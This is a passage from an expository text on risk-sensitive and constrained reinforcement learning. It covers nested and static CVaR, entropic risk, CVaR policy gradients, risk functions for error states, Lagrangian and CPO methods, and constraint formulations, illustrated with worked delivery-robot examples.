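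The probabilities and the measure are the same as the night before. The only change is that the contract, which had accounted for the entire better half of days, is no longer possible. This reversal is called time inconsistency. Ruszczyński and Zhang (2025) define time consistency in *Reinforcement Learning with Markov Risk Measures and Multipattern Risk Approximation*. If two plans give the same reward now, and the first scores at least as well as the second from the next stage on, whatever state comes next, then a time-consistent measure must score the first plan at least as well today.

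To deal with reversals, the designer can either change the risk measure so that they cannot occur, or keep the measure and let the policy use more of the agent's history.

### Nested measures

A *static* risk measure scores the whole return once, from the start. A *dynamic* or nested measure applies a one-step measure $\rho$ at every stage:

$$\rho\Big(R_0+\gamma\,\rho\big(R_1+\gamma\,\rho(R_2+\dots)\big)\Big)$$

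Ruszczyński proved that time-consistent measures must have this recursive form, under mild conditions such as monotonicity. The Bellman equation then still holds, with $\rho$ in place of the average over next states. In the example, the nested CVaR in the morning is 4 for the short route and 6 for the long route, so the robot plans the long route the night before and keeps to the plan.

However, the nested score covers less than the worst half of days. The short route's score of 4 averages over the worst half of deliveries on the worst half of mornings, which is a quarter of all days. The fraction shrinks quickly with more stages. With ten stages at 10 per cent each, the score can depend entirely on outcomes with a combined probability of one in ten billion. Moghimi and Ku, in *Risk-sensitive actor-critic with static spectral risk measures*, object that a fixed risk level at every step can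 make policies too conservative and that a suitable level is hard to choose.

Nested measures are also hard to estimate, because most risk measures need many samples of what follows the same state and action. Ruszczyński and Zhang use small batches instead. To estimate one version of their measure, translated from costs to returns, the agent draws $N$ possible next states, keeps the worst value among them and averages these worst values over many draws. With $N=2$, the chance that at least one of two short trips crashes is 0.0975, so the short route scores 4.15. The spectral measure with weights $2(1-p)$ gives the same score, but here the agent needs only two samples at a time. It does need a simulator that it can restart from the same state.

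The same nesting can account for uncertainty about the model. Han, He and Liu (2026), in *Robust Bayesian Dynamic Programming for On-policy Risk-sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, apply an inner risk measure to random outcomes and an outer one to uncertainty about the transition probabilities. If the crash rate is again equally likely to be 1 or 9 per cent, pooling the two possibilities gives a 10 per cent CVaR of −20, as before. Computing the CVaR separately for each rate gives 4 at 1 per cent and −44 at 9 per cent, and an outer CVaR over the worse half of models gives −44. Their agent alternates between updating its beliefs about the transitions and recomputing its values.

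### Remembering the reward so far

The other way out keeps the static measure. Written as an optimized certainty equivalent, CVaR is

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(R)=\max_\lambda\Big\{\lambda+\frac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\min(R-\lambda,0)\big]\Big\}$$

For a fixed target $\lambda$, the agent only has to minimise its average shortfall below $\lambda$. This objective is an ordinary average, so dynamic programming works again if the state records the reward collected so far. An outer search then finds the best $\lambda$.

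In the example, the best target is 10. On a delivery morning with nothing collected, the short route falls 60 short of the target on 5 per cent of trips, so its average shortfall is 3. The long route always falls 4 short, so the robot takes the short route, as it planned the night before.

If the robot had already earned 4 that morning, it would take the long route, which would bring it exactly to 10 and leave no shortfall, while the short route would leave an average shortfall of 2.8. A robot 20 behind would take the short route, because it would miss the target either way and only the average would count. An agent with a static CVaR objective is therefore more careful when it is ahead. Moghimi and Ku concede that this may seem unintuitive, but it follows from limiting bad outcomes over the whole run, since an agent that is ahead can still stay out of the worst fraction, unlike one that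 is far behind.

Including the running total in the state makes the problem much larger. If each step can bring one of two rewards, the number of possible totals can double with every step, and Marthe warns that complexity can become exponential. With discounting, the state also needs the current discount factor, because a reward of 10 late in the run adds less to the total than the same reward at the start.

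### The exponential exception

Entropic risk avoids both problems. It depends on the average of $e^{-\beta R}$, and the exponential of a sum is a product:

$$e^{-\beta(r+R')}=e^{-\beta r}\,e^{-\beta R'}$$

Whatever the agent has already earned is a common factor for all its options, so it can't change their order. Without discounting, let $Z(s,a)$ be the lowest achievable average of $e^{-\beta R}$ after action $a$ in state $s$. It satisfies the exponential Bellman equation:

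$$Z(s,a)=e^{-\beta r(s,a)}\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,\min_{a'}Z(s',a')$$

The score itself is $Q(s,a)=-\frac{1}{\beta}\ln Z(s,a)$. Lower $Z$ means a higher score, hence the minimum.

To learn $Q$ from samples, an agent has to average the exponentials $e^{-\beta R}$ before taking the logarithm. If it takes the logarithm first, a single short trip gives the estimate $-\frac{1}{\beta}\ln e^{-\beta R}$, which is just $R$. The agent then loses its risk aversion, because the average of many such estimates is 7, the risk-neutral value, while the true score at $\beta=0.1$ is −20.5.

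Vivek Borkar's Q-learning algorithm of 2002 does so for tasks that run forever. Such tasks have no final return, so the agent optimises the long-run growth rate of the exponentials instead. After taking action $a$ in state $s$ and reaching $s'$, it updates its estimate with step size $\eta$:

$$Z(s,a)\leftarrow Z(s,a)+\eta\left[\frac{e^{-\beta r(s,a)}\min_{a'}Z(s',a')}{Z(s_0,a_0)}-Z(s,a)\right]$$

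The pair $(s_0,a_0)$ is a fixed reference. The division keeps the products from growing or shrinking without limit. As the estimates settle, $Z(s_0,a_0)$ approaches the growth factor per step, and $-\frac{1}{\beta}\ln Z(s_0,a_0)$ gives the long-run score per step.

Borkar proved that the algorithm converges, but it can perform poorly before it does. In *Two-timescale variational Q-learning for ergodic risk-sensitive control of Markov chains*, Sassone and Pang (2026) point out that multiplying by an exponential and dividing by a changing estimate can both amplify errors. Their alternative stores the logarithm and learns, on a faster schedule, the pessimistic transition probabilities that entropic risk implies. They tested it on a single-server queue, where the agent chooses the service effort without knowing the arrival and service rates. They report smaller average errors and less variability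 than with Borkar's algorithm, especially in short runs. In *Finite Time Analysis of Risk-Sensitive RL via Noisy Power Iteration*, Mirza, Murthy and colleagues (2026) bound the error of another variant of this kind of Q-learning. Halving the error takes about four times as many samples, as in much of statistics, but the bound also contains constants that depend on the problem.

#### Discounting breaks the symmetry

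With a discount factor, a reward that arrives $t$ steps from now is multiplied by $\beta\gamma^t$ in the exponent. At $\gamma=0.9$, the agent's risk aversion towards an event twenty steps away is 12 per cent of what it will be when the event arrives. The best policy therefore changes with time, even in an environment that stays the same.

In 1975, Evan Porteus proposed a recursion that holds risk aversion constant. *Reinforcement Learning for Exponential Utility* (Thoppe, Prashanth and colleagues, 2026) turns it into two Q-learning algorithms and proves that both converge. One of them uses a second, faster estimate to average the exponentials before taking the logarithm. In the paper's example, a safe action gives no reward and leaves the state unchanged. A risky action gives a reward of 1 but has a 1 per cent chance of leading to a trap, where the reward is −10 at every step forever. With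 a discount factor of 0.9, the risk-neutral values are 0.826 for the safe action and 0.917 for the risky one. With a risk parameter of 0.1, they become 0 and −47.59, and the agent chooses the safe action.

Porteus's recursion and the exponential utility of the discounted return are different objectives. If the short route's gamble is one step in the future, with $\gamma=0.9$ and $\beta=0.1$, the exponential utility discounts the returns to 9 and −45, then scores the gamble at −15.9. The recursion scores the original gamble at −20.5, then discounts that score to −18.5. Thoppe and colleagues distinguish the two objectives in their introduction but later state a theorem that equates them. The two agree in the trap example only because nothing random happens after the risky step. Where later steps are also random, the algorithms optimise the recursion rather than the exponential utility of the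 discounted return.

### Giving bad surprises more weight

Mihatsch and Neuneier took a simpler approach in 2002, which changes one line of Q-learning. An ordinary Q-learning agent computes the temporal-difference error after each step, the gap between what it got and what it expected:

$$\delta=r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a')-Q(s,a)$$

The agent moves $Q(s,a)$ by a fraction of the error $\delta$. Mihatsch and Neuneier multiply positive errors by $1-\kappa$ and negative ones by $1+\kappa$, where $\kappa$ lies between −1 and 1. A positive $\kappa$ gives worse-than-expected outcomes more weight than better-than-expected ones, so the estimate settles below the average.

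For the short route, the estimate $v$ settles where the weighted errors balance:

$$0.95\,(1-\kappa)(10-v)=0.05\,(1+\kappa)(v+50)$$

This gives 7 at $\kappa=0$, 1.8 at $\kappa=0.5$, and −20 at $\kappa=0.9$. The robot switches to the long route once $\kappa$ exceeds about 0.15. The method doesn't need an enlarged state, and it doesn't use exponentials, so numbers don't overflow.

Han and colleagues class it as an early dynamic method because the weighting acts at each step. It therefore shares the drawback of other nested measures, which is that the designer can say how $\kappa$ weights a single surprise but not what fraction of whole runs the final policy protects.

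### Learning the whole distribution

Distributional reinforcement learning estimates the full distribution of returns for each state and action, so an agent can compute any risk measure from it. A common representation is a list of $N$ quantiles, each with an equal share of the probability. With 20 quantiles, the return distribution for the short route is one value of −50 and nineteen values of 10. The average of the lowest two values is the 10 per cent CVaR.

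The agent learns each quantile by quantile regression. To learn the quantile at level $\tau$, it raises its estimate by a small step times $\tau$ when a sampled return is higher, and lowers it by the same step times $1-\tau$ when the return is lower. These increases and decreases balance on average when a fraction $\tau$ of returns falls below the estimate. The agent can form sampled returns without completing a run by adding the reward it just received to each of the discounted quantiles it has already learned for the next state.

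Many algorithms choose, in each state, the action whose returns have the best tail, but this brings back the inconsistency. On a delivery morning, a robot using such an algorithm would compare 4 with 6 and take the long route, although the short route gives the best CVaR over all days. The resulting policy is also not the best one under a nested measure, because the agent passes the ordinary distribution of returns back from state to state. Moghimi and Ku cite Lim and Malik (2022), who showed this, and warn that such estimates can be too optimistic or too conservative.

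Marthe shows how general the limitation is. In work first published with Aurélien Garivier and Claire Vernade in 2023, he asked which measures an agent can optimise exactly by working backwards with full distributions and picking the best-scoring action at each step. He studied tasks with a fixed number of steps and no discounting. A suitable measure must have two properties:

- Independence: if the agent prefers one gamble to another, it still prefers it after both are mixed, in the same proportion, with a third.
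- Translation: adding the same sure amount to both gambles doesn't change the preference.

CVaR lacks the first property, because in the contract-mornings example, mixing each route with a payment of 100 reverses the robot's choice. Logarithmic utility lacks the second, because the preferred route depends on the owner's wealth. Among continuous measures, only exponential utilities and their limiting case, the ordinary average, have both properties.

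The theorem applies to the standard backward recursion on the original state, so CVaR can still be optimised by other means, such as adding the running total to the state. Evaluation is also easier than optimisation. Marthe proves that, for a fixed policy, the error in an estimated CVaR falls in proportion to the resolution of the stored distribution. He uses this result to build an approximate planner, which computes the best entropic policies over the whole range of $\beta$ and uses them as proxies for other objectives. In the contract example the entropic policies are the two routes, and comparing their static CVaRs, 7 and 6, identifies the right one. In harder tasks this method may miss the best policy, because an entropic agent does not become more careful after a good start.

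### A faulty shortcut for CVaR

Chow and colleagues (2015) used a popular method for CVaR planning that records a tail fraction in the state instead of the running total. The fraction changes as the run unfolds, and a Bellman-like equation links the fractions at successive steps. *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes* (Hau, Delage and colleagues, 2023) showed that this method, which had seemed exact, can return the wrong policy however finely the agent divides the range of fractions.

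A robot can accept a sure return of −1 or take a job. Half the time, the job returns 0. The other half, the robot must choose between a sure −2 and a gamble that returns +10 with probability 0.8 and −10 with probability 0.2. The owner judges each policy by its CVaR, here the average return over the worst half of outcomes. If the robot takes the job and plans to choose the sure −2, this average is −2. If it plans to gamble, the worst half is −10 in a fifth of cases and 0 in the rest, which also averages −2. Choosing between the two at random gives −2 again, so the robot should accept the sure −1.

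The faulty method treats CVaR as a game in which an adversary divides the worst half of outcomes between the two branches, and the robot picks its option after seeing the division. If the adversary assigns only a few of the second branch's outcomes to the tail, the robot picks the sure −2 to avoid a tail full of −10s. If the adversary assigns many, the robot picks the gamble, whose tail then includes some wins. The adversary's best division gives a score of −0.67. This looks better than −1, so the robot takes the job and ends up with −2.

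In reality, the robot must commit to an option before any such division happens. The equation is correct for evaluating a fixed policy, but it fails when the agent also maximises over policies, because the order of the maximum and the minimum matters. Hau and colleagues found the same flaw in a similar method for EVaR, but showed that this kind of decomposition does work for VaR.

### Learning from the tail alone

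Policy gradient methods skip the values and adjust the policy's parameters $\theta$ directly. For CVaR, Tamar, Glassner and Mannor (2015) gave the standard version in *Optimizing the CVaR via Sampling*. With $q$ as the VaR at tail fraction $\alpha$, the gradient is

$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha=\frac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\mathbf{1}\{R\le q\}\,(R-q)\sum_t\nabla_\theta\ln\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)\Big]$$

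The agent runs its current policy many times, sorts the runs by return and keeps only the worst fraction $\alpha$. It then lowers the probability of the actions in those runs, most of all in the runs that fell furthest below $q$. The method optimises the static measure, but only over policies that the parameters can express. If the policy doesn't receive the running total of rewards, it can't become more careful when that total is high.

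At a tail fraction of 5 per cent, only 20 runs in a batch of 400 affect the policy. Greenberg, Chow and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning*, identified a second fault, which they called "blindness to success". Suppose a robot crashes on 30 per cent of its runs at the start of training, always for a return of −50. The worst 10 per cent of runs are then all crashes, so $q$ is also −50, every term $R-q$ is zero, and the gradient vanishes. The robot could learn from the good deliveries among the other 70 per cent of runs, but the algorithm discards them.

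Greenberg and colleagues made two changes. They started training with the whole distribution of outcomes and gradually narrowed it to the target fraction, so that the agent first learned from its successes. They also sampled difficult training conditions more often than they occur naturally, and reweighted the results to correct for this. In maze navigation, driving and resource allocation, the combination improved risk aversion, including in cases where the standard method failed completely. The second change requires control over the training conditions, which is usually possible in a simulator but not on a public road.

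Later work has changed the objective as well as the sampling. Moghimi and Ku optimise any static spectral measure with a bounded weight function, including a mixture of the average and CVaR. With some weight on the average, the robot that crashes on 30 per cent of its runs gets a useful gradient from its good deliveries. Their algorithm is an actor-critic method, which means that one network (the actor) chooses actions and another (the critic) estimates what they lead to. It repeats two steps:

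1. From the critic's current distribution of returns at the start of a run, compute the function $h$ that turns the spectral measure into an average of $h(R)$. For CVaR, $h$ is the shortfall formula with $\lambda$ set to the current VaR.
2. Hold $h$ fixed and improve the actor, on a state that includes the running total and the discount factor.

Unlike a pure tail gradient, this method can train the critic on every transition, and it can store and reuse old ones. Moghimi and Ku prove that, with finitely many states, actions and possible rewards, the objective never falls from one round to the next and converges. They don't prove that the method reaches the best policy, since the alternation can stop at a local optimum.

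An agent can also learn from a fixed dataset, with a penalty that keeps its policy close to the one that produced the data. The agent then causes no new accidents while it learns, but its estimate of the tail depends on which accidents the dataset contains.

### How much data does caution need?

Caution about rare events needs data about rare events. Suppose a run lasts $H$ steps with a reward between 0 and 1 at each. A policy returns the maximum, $H$, except with a small probability $p$, when it returns 0. Its entropic score is

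$$-\frac{1}{\beta}\ln\big(p+(1-p)\,e^{-\beta H}\big)$$

Even a failure with probability $p = e^{-\beta H}$ lowers the score by about $0.69/\beta$, so an agent must detect failures that happen about once in $e^{\beta H}$ runs. With $\beta=1$, that is once in 22,000 runs for $H=10$ steps and once in 485 million for $H=20$.

Fei and colleagues proved in 2020 that no algorithm can avoid this kind of exponential growth in $|\beta|H$ in the worst case. Their upper bound grew much faster, with $|\beta|H^2$ in the exponent. They narrowed the gap between the two bounds in 2021 with an analysis based on the exponential Bellman equation, and Essakine and colleagues worked on closing it in 2026. Better algorithms can bring performance closer to the lower bound, but they can't remove the exponential growth. A designer can choose $\beta$ with the length of the task in mind, because a value that is mild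 over ten steps may make a task of a thousand steps unlearnable.

Nested measures have a similar problem. Ruszczyński and Zhang's regret bound, which limits the total loss from imperfect choices during learning, contains the factor $N^{H-1}$, where $N$ is the batch size and $H$ is the number of steps. With the smallest batch, $N=2$, and twenty steps, this factor is 524,288. This is an upper bound, so the algorithm may do much better in practice. Static CVaR needs less data because the worst tenth of runs makes up a tenth of the data however long the runs are, though the agent then has to learn over the enlarged state.

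### What the experiments have tested

Exponential objectives also strain the arithmetic. In the CartPole task, where an agent gets a reward of 1 for each step that it keeps a pole balanced, 100 steps at $\beta=1$ give an exponential of $e^{-100}$, about $4\times10^{-44}$. A neural network can't learn much from numbers that small. Granados and Pacheco (2026), in *Risk-Sensitive Exponential Actor Critic*, trained networks on the exponential values directly with four settings of $\beta$, and only one of the four learned a good policy. (Their sign convention is the reverse of the one used here, so that negative $\beta$ means risk aversion.)

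The remedy is to store the logarithm of the exponential value in the critic, subtract a common constant from the exponents before computing the gradient in the training step, and clip whatever remains too large. With these changes, the agent learned optimal policies on CartPole in all four settings.

They then tested whether the resulting agent, rsEAC, avoids risk in a modified pendulum task. They added random noise with a standard deviation of 1 to the reward whenever the cart moved slightly to the right of centre. Across five training runs, the risk-averse agent kept out of the noisy region, the risk-seeking agent preferred it, and both earned high average returns. An earlier actor-critic method for the same objective became unstable, and neither showed these preferences nor earned high average returns.

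The harder tests used three simulated robots, Swimmer, HalfCheetah and Ant. Granados and Pacheco rewarded speed in either direction and added noise on one side of the track, with a standard deviation of 10 for the first two robots and 7 for Ant. Over ten runs per task, rsEAC spent little time in the noisy regions. It beat the earlier exponential method on every task. It roughly matched mean-variance policy iteration, a strong method based on the variance of rewards, and did better on Ant.

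These results show that the numerical repairs work, but the tests favor cautious agents. The added noise averages zero and the robot can run the other way for the same reward, so avoiding the noise doesn't lower its average reward. The noise includes large bonuses as often as large losses, and nothing breaks. Granados and Pacheco also added the robot's horizontal position to the agent's observations. Otherwise, the agent would have had no direct way to tell where the noisy region began.

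The paper acknowledges that the repairs may not be enough in every setting and that $\beta$ needs tuning for each task. In a 10 by 10 grid with a cliff, moderately risk-averse agents took longer paths away from the edge. At the most extreme setting, $\beta=-10$, the values exploded and the agent never reached its goal.

Moghimi and Ku use tests in which the penalties for risky behaviour lower the average reward as well as making it more variable. In one set of control tasks, an agent that moves faster than a threshold speed has a 0.1 probability of a penalty of 70 at each step, so it has to weigh the extra reward from speed against a rare, large loss. The penalty averages 7 per step, with a standard deviation of 21. In other tasks, tilting too far brings a penalty of 30 or 50 with the same probability. A trading task uses a simulated price that drifts back towards 1. The agent pays a cost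 that grows with the square of each trade, and a further penalty for stock it still holds at the end. Its objective is the CVaR, the average result over the worst 20 per cent of runs. Moghimi and Ku report that their methods consistently outperform earlier risk-sensitive ones, whether the agent learns from fresh experience or from a fixed dataset. The comparison supports their case for static risk measures, though the penalties and prices all come from formulas they wrote.

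Tests on physical robots are less common. Liu, van Kampen and de Croon (2022), in *Adaptive Risk-Tendency*, trained a nano quadcopter, a palm-sized drone, to fly through unfamiliar cluttered spaces. The drone learned a distribution of returns, used the spread of its lower tail to estimate how uncertain its situation was, and became more cautious as that spread grew. In simulation and in real flights, it did better than a drone that maximised the average return and one that was always risk-averse. The best degree of caution varied from state to state, so no single value of $\beta$ or $\alpha$ is best at every step.

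## How does a risk function limit the chance of entering a dangerous state?

A risk function measures, separately from the reward, how likely a policy is to reach one of the error states that the designers have marked. The agent looks for the highest average return among policies for which this risk is low enough.

### Risk as a probability

Geibel and Wysotzki call the set of error states $\Phi$. A run ends when the agent enters one of them, or when it enters a harmless end state such as a goal. The risk of a state $s$ under a policy $\pi$ is the probability of ever reaching $\Phi$ from there:

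$$\rho^{\pi}(s)=P\big(s_t\in\Phi\ \text{for some}\ t\ \big|\ s_0=s\big)$$

This $\rho$ is a function of a state, whereas the $\rho$ in the coherence axioms is a function of a distribution of returns. An error state has a risk of 1, a goal state has a risk of 0, and the risk of any other state depends on the policy.

Geibel and Wysotzki object to the seemingly simpler method of giving each error state a large negative reward, because the designer then doesn't know how probable an error is under the resulting policy and can't set a limit on that probability.

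To learn the probability with ordinary reinforcement learning, they rewrite it as a sum. They add a cost signal $\bar r_t$ beside the reward. It equals 1 on the step that takes the agent from an error state to a final resting state, and 0 on every other step. This can happen only once, so the costs of a run add up to 1 if the agent reached an error state and to 0 if it didn't. The mean of a quantity that is always 0 or 1 is the probability that it is 1. Therefore

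$$\rho^{\pi}(s)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\bar r_t\ \Big|\ s_0=s\Big]$$

The agent incurs the cost when it leaves the error state rather than when it enters, so the formula also holds for runs that start in an error state. The sum has no discount factor because a crash in the distant future counts as much as an immediate one.

Risk now has the same form as value, so it satisfies a Bellman equation. If a robot must cross two junctions and has a 3 per cent chance of crashing at each, the risk is 0.03 at the second junction and $0.03+0.97\times0.03=0.0591$ at the first. A variant of Q-learning can estimate these risks one step at a time.

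Geibel and Wysotzki don't ask for the lowest possible risk, which a delivery robot could achieve by staying in the depot. They maximise value while the risk from each relevant starting state stays at or below a threshold $\omega$, which the user chooses:

$$\max_\pi V^\pi\quad\text{subject to}\quad \rho^\pi(s)\le\omega$$

The threshold $\omega$ applies to a single run. A robot with a risk of 0.02 per delivery has about a 64 per cent chance of at least one crash in fifty deliveries, so an owner who wants a low risk over a whole year needs a much smaller $\omega$.

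### Searching for the right weight

Suppose a crash is now an error state and returns 0 instead of −50. The short route averages 9.5 with a risk of 0.05, and the long route still returns 6 with no risk. If the risk limit $\omega$ is 0.02, the robot should take the long route.

Geibel and Wysotzki's algorithm combines the two quantities into $\xi V^\pi-\rho^\pi$, where the weight $\xi$ sets the importance of value. It then adjusts $\xi$:

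1. Set $\xi$ to 0 and learn. Value has no influence, so the agent approaches the policy with the lowest risk. If that policy exceeds $\omega$, the limit is probably impossible to meet.
2. Raise $\xi$ slightly and learn again, starting from the previous estimates of value and risk.
3. Stop when the risk from a relevant starting state passes $\omega$, and use a policy from before that point.

The robot would switch to the short route if $\xi$ exceeded $0.05/3.5$, or one seventieth. That would raise its risk to 0.05, which is above the limit, so it keeps the long route.

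When value and risk have the same discount factor, the weighted objective ranks policies in the same order as a reward with an extra penalty of $1/\xi$ for entering an error state. In this example, the robot changes routes at a penalty of 70, just as it did when the crash was part of its reward. The algorithm is therefore still searching for a penalty, but it sets the size by measuring the risk, so the designer doesn't have to guess it.

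The search can miss good policies. Suppose a third route averages 7 with a risk of 0.02. It meets the limit and has a higher average than the long route, but no value of $\xi$ selects it, because the long route scores higher when $\xi$ is below one seventieth and the short route scores higher when $\xi$ is above it. The robot could do even better by choosing randomly between the short and long routes. Taking the short route 40 per cent of the time would give an average of 7.4 and a risk of exactly 0.02. Geibel and Wysotzki knew that the best policies for such problems generally involve randomness, but they considered only deterministic policies because they wanted efficiency and predictable behaviour from the agent.

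If the agent discounts rewards but not risk, learning may oscillate instead of converging. Discounting the risk as well restores convergence in finite problems with a fixed $\xi$, but it understates distant dangers.

The algorithm's test environment is a grid of 6 by 6 cells. Eleven error states line two adjacent edges. One goal is close to the corner where those edges meet, and the other is in the opposite corner. Reaching either goal earns a reward of 1. The agent moves in an unintended direction with probability 0.21, and the discount factor of 0.9 makes the reward worth more the sooner the agent reaches a goal.

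With $\omega=0.13$, the minimum-risk policy keeps all 25 other cells below the threshold and has an average value of 0.442. From some cells it heads for the distant goal even though the dangerous one is nearer. The maximum-value policy averages 0.46, but two cells near the edges exceed the threshold. The algorithm stopped at $\xi=0.64$ with a policy between the two that kept every cell within the threshold. The minimum-risk policy's average value is only about 4 per cent below the best, so the experiment shows how the method works but isn't a demanding test of it.

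### The feed tank

In the second experiment, a tank feeds a distillation column, which separates two substances. The column works best when the outflow from the tank stays near 0.8, but the inflow is random. The agent chooses the outflow at each of 16 steps, and the reward is minus the squared deviation from 0.8. The system enters an error state whenever the tank level leaves the range from 0.25 to 0.75.

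Li and colleagues had solved this problem in 2002 with a mathematical program that assumed linear dynamics and normally distributed inflows. Geibel and Wysotzki compared that solution's results with those of two learned controllers, averaged over ten training runs each, with 1,000 test runs per policy. One controller could observe the tank level, while the other followed a fixed schedule of outflows, as Li and colleagues' solution did.

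| Controller | Squared deviation, ω = 0.2 | Squared deviation, ω = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, fixed schedule | 0.0123 | 0.0484 |
| Learned, observes the level | 0.0076 | 0.0200 |
| Learned, fixed schedule | 0.0104 | 0.0622 |

The controller that observed the level did best at both thresholds, but it had information that Li and colleagues' schedule did not use. Of the two fixed schedules, the learned one did better at the looser threshold and worse at the tighter one. The stronger argument for learning is that it does not require linear dynamics or normal noise. In a harder version, the concentrations of the two substances also had to stay within limits, and their inflow concentrations followed a distribution with two peaks. The lowest risk the algorithm found was 0.062, so it could not have met a threshold of 0.05. Geibel and Wysotzki suspected that including more information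 in the state would lower the risk.

The tank also shows why a low variance is not evidence of safety. A controller that always sets the outflow to 0.8 has zero deviation on every run, so its return has no variance. But it ignores the tank's level. With the inflows in the experiment, the average level after four steps would be 0.74, just under the upper limit of 0.75, and random variation would put the level over the limit at that step on about 30 per cent of runs. Geibel and Wysotzki applied Mihatsch and Neuneier's algorithm, which gives extra weight to outcomes that are worse than expected, and it produced this controller at every setting of its risk parameter. The reward doesn't depend on the level, so there were no such outcomes to weight.

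### From error states to cost limits

Geibel and Wysotzki's problem is a special case of the constrained Markov decision process (CMDP), an MDP with a cost signal and a limit on it. Eitan Altman's 1999 book set out the general theory. In the usual version, the agent solves

$$\max_\pi \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t r_t\Big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t c_t\Big]\le d$$

where $c_t$ is the cost at step $t$ and $d$ is the limit. A run usually continues after a violation, so costs can accumulate, and the constraint then limits an average amount of violation rather than a probability.

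If every step in an unsafe state adds 1 to the total, the expected undiscounted total is at least the probability of entering such a state, so limiting the expected total to 0.05 also limits the probability to 0.05. But this limit can be stricter than necessary. If 1 per cent of a policy's runs enter an unsafe state and stay for ten steps, the expected total is 0.1, and the limit excludes the policy even though its probability of entering an unsafe state is only 0.01. A limit above 1 does not restrict the probability.

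#### Lagrangian methods

The most common algorithms turn the constraint into an adjustable penalty. They subtract the cost from the reward, weighted by a Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$, and alternate between two updates. One improves the policy for the current $\lambda$. The other raises $\lambda$ if the average cost $C$ exceeds the limit and lowers it otherwise:

$$\lambda\leftarrow\max\{0,\ \lambda+\eta\,(C-d)\}$$

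with a step size $\eta$. In the delivery example, let a crash cost 1 and let $d$ be 0.02. Starting from $\lambda=0$, the robot takes the short route, whose cost of 0.05 is too high, so $\lambda$ rises. Past 70 the robot changes to the long route, with zero cost, and $\lambda$ begins to fall until the robot changes back. It ends up on the short route in 40 per cent of rounds. The cost averaged over those rounds is exactly 0.02, but no single round has a cost of 0.02. If training stops in the wrong round, the owner gets a robot with two and a half times the permitted risk. Stooke and colleagues reduced such swings in 2020 by adjusting the multiplier with a controller of the kind that keeps a thermostat from overshooting.

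Wagner, Kanwar and Ong (2025) point out in *SB-TRPO* that when the limit is zero, the multiplier can only rise, because cost can't go below zero. If the multiplier starts small, the policy may stay unsafe for a long time, and if it starts large, the policy may become overly conservative and never recover.

#### Constrained policy optimisation

Constrained policy optimisation (CPO), which Joshua Achiam and colleagues introduced in 2017, is designed to keep every update within the cost limit. Each update searches only policies close to the current one, where estimates of reward and cost from recent data are still fairly accurate. It selects the policy with the highest estimated reward among those that meet the limit. If none does, it reduces cost as fast as possible, regardless of reward.

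Wagner and colleagues show that this recovery step can trap the agent when the cost limit is zero. In their example, the agent has to enter a second state to earn its reward, and one of the two actions there incurs a cost. Entering and then picking the safe action is both safe and the best possible policy. But early in training, the agent still sometimes picks the unsafe action, so entering more often would raise the cost. CPO therefore never increases the probability of entering. If that probability starts at 0.3, the agent never earns more than 30 per cent of the best reward. Their own algorithm requires only part of the possible cost reduction in each round, and they prove that an idealised version reaches the best safe policy in finite problems.

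### What exactly should the limit apply to?

*A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) compares seven kinds of constraint. They include limits on the expected total cost, on the probability of entering an unsafe state, on the total cost of every run and on the cost at every step. A designer can also limit the CVaR of the total cost, which is the average total cost over the worst fraction of runs.

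The choice of risk function can reverse the ranking of two policies. Suppose a run lasts 1,000 steps and each step inside a danger zone has a cost of 1. Policy A crosses the edge of the zone on every run and spends 20 steps inside. Policy B avoids the zone on 98 runs in 100 but spends all 1,000 steps inside it on the other two. Both policies have an average cost of 20 per run.

| Limit | Policy A | Policy B |
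|---|---|---|
| Expected total cost at most 25 | 20, passes | 20, passes |
| Probability of any violation at most 0.05 | 1, fails | 0.02, passes |
| CVaR of cost over the worst 5% of runs at most 25 | 20, passes | 400, fails |
| Total cost at most 25 on every run | 20, passes | up to 1,000, fails |
| No cost in any state | fails | fails |

The right limit depends on how the harm occurs. If the first step into the zone destroys the robot, the time it spends there is irrelevant, and the limit on probability correctly favours policy B. If harm builds up, as with heat or radiation, policy A may be harmless while policy B ruins two robots in a hundred. The expected total is the same for both policies in either case. Wagner and colleagues consider a limit on the expected total suitable for consumption or wear, but not where any violation is catastrophic.

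In the navigation tasks of *Safety Gymnasium*, a widely used set of simulated tests, runs last 1,000 steps and the usual limit is an average cost of 25 per run. If each step in a hazard costs 1, that limit allows one run in forty to spend every step in a hazard. A light touch and a violent collision also count the same unless the designers give them different costs.

Wagner and colleagues' results contain a case that looks much like policy B. On a task where a simulated car circles inside a boundary, PPO-Lagrangian had an average cost of 22, which would satisfy the customary limit. It had no violations in 86 per cent of episodes, so the remaining 14 per cent must have averaged about 157. The figures combine five training runs that differed widely, so one badly trained policy may account for much of the total. The average alone would not show an owner how the cost was distributed.

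Stricter limits are harder to enforce. Wachi and colleagues note that most work on probability limits relies on approximations or extra assumptions, such as known linear dynamics. For limits at every step, many methods borrow tools from control theory, such as energy functions that filter the agent's actions. Limiting the expected total remains popular partly because the total has the same form as value, so ordinary learning algorithms need little change. But of the 18 methods that Wachi and colleagues list for this limit and for learning by interaction, 12 have no proof of safety, five have a proof that applies only after learning has converged, and one has a proof that also covers training.

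### Learning about error states by entering them

An agent that explores at random finds error states by entering them, and it needs many such visits to estimate their probability. If a robot estimates its risk by counting crashes, the relative error is roughly one divided by the square root of the number of crashes, so an error of 10 per cent takes about 100 crashes. That means about 2,000 trips if the risk per trip is 0.05, and 100,000 if it is 0.001. After 300 trips without a crash, one can be 95 per cent confident only that the risk is below 1 per cent. Each estimate also applies to only one policy, and the policy keeps changing during learning.

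García and Fernández (2014), in *Safe Exploration of State and Action Spaces in Reinforcement Learning*, base a state's risk on its familiarity instead of estimating it. Their agent stores states it has seen while imitating a safe but mediocre controller. A new state has a risk of 0 if it lies within a set distance of a stored one, and a risk of 1 otherwise. The agent makes small random changes to its actions to look for improvements, and the original controller takes over when the agent reaches an unfamiliar state. They tested the method on car parking, pole balancing, helicopter hovering and business management. The original controller must be safe and able to recover from states it may never have encountered. Larger random changes help the agent find better behaviour faster but make damage more likely.

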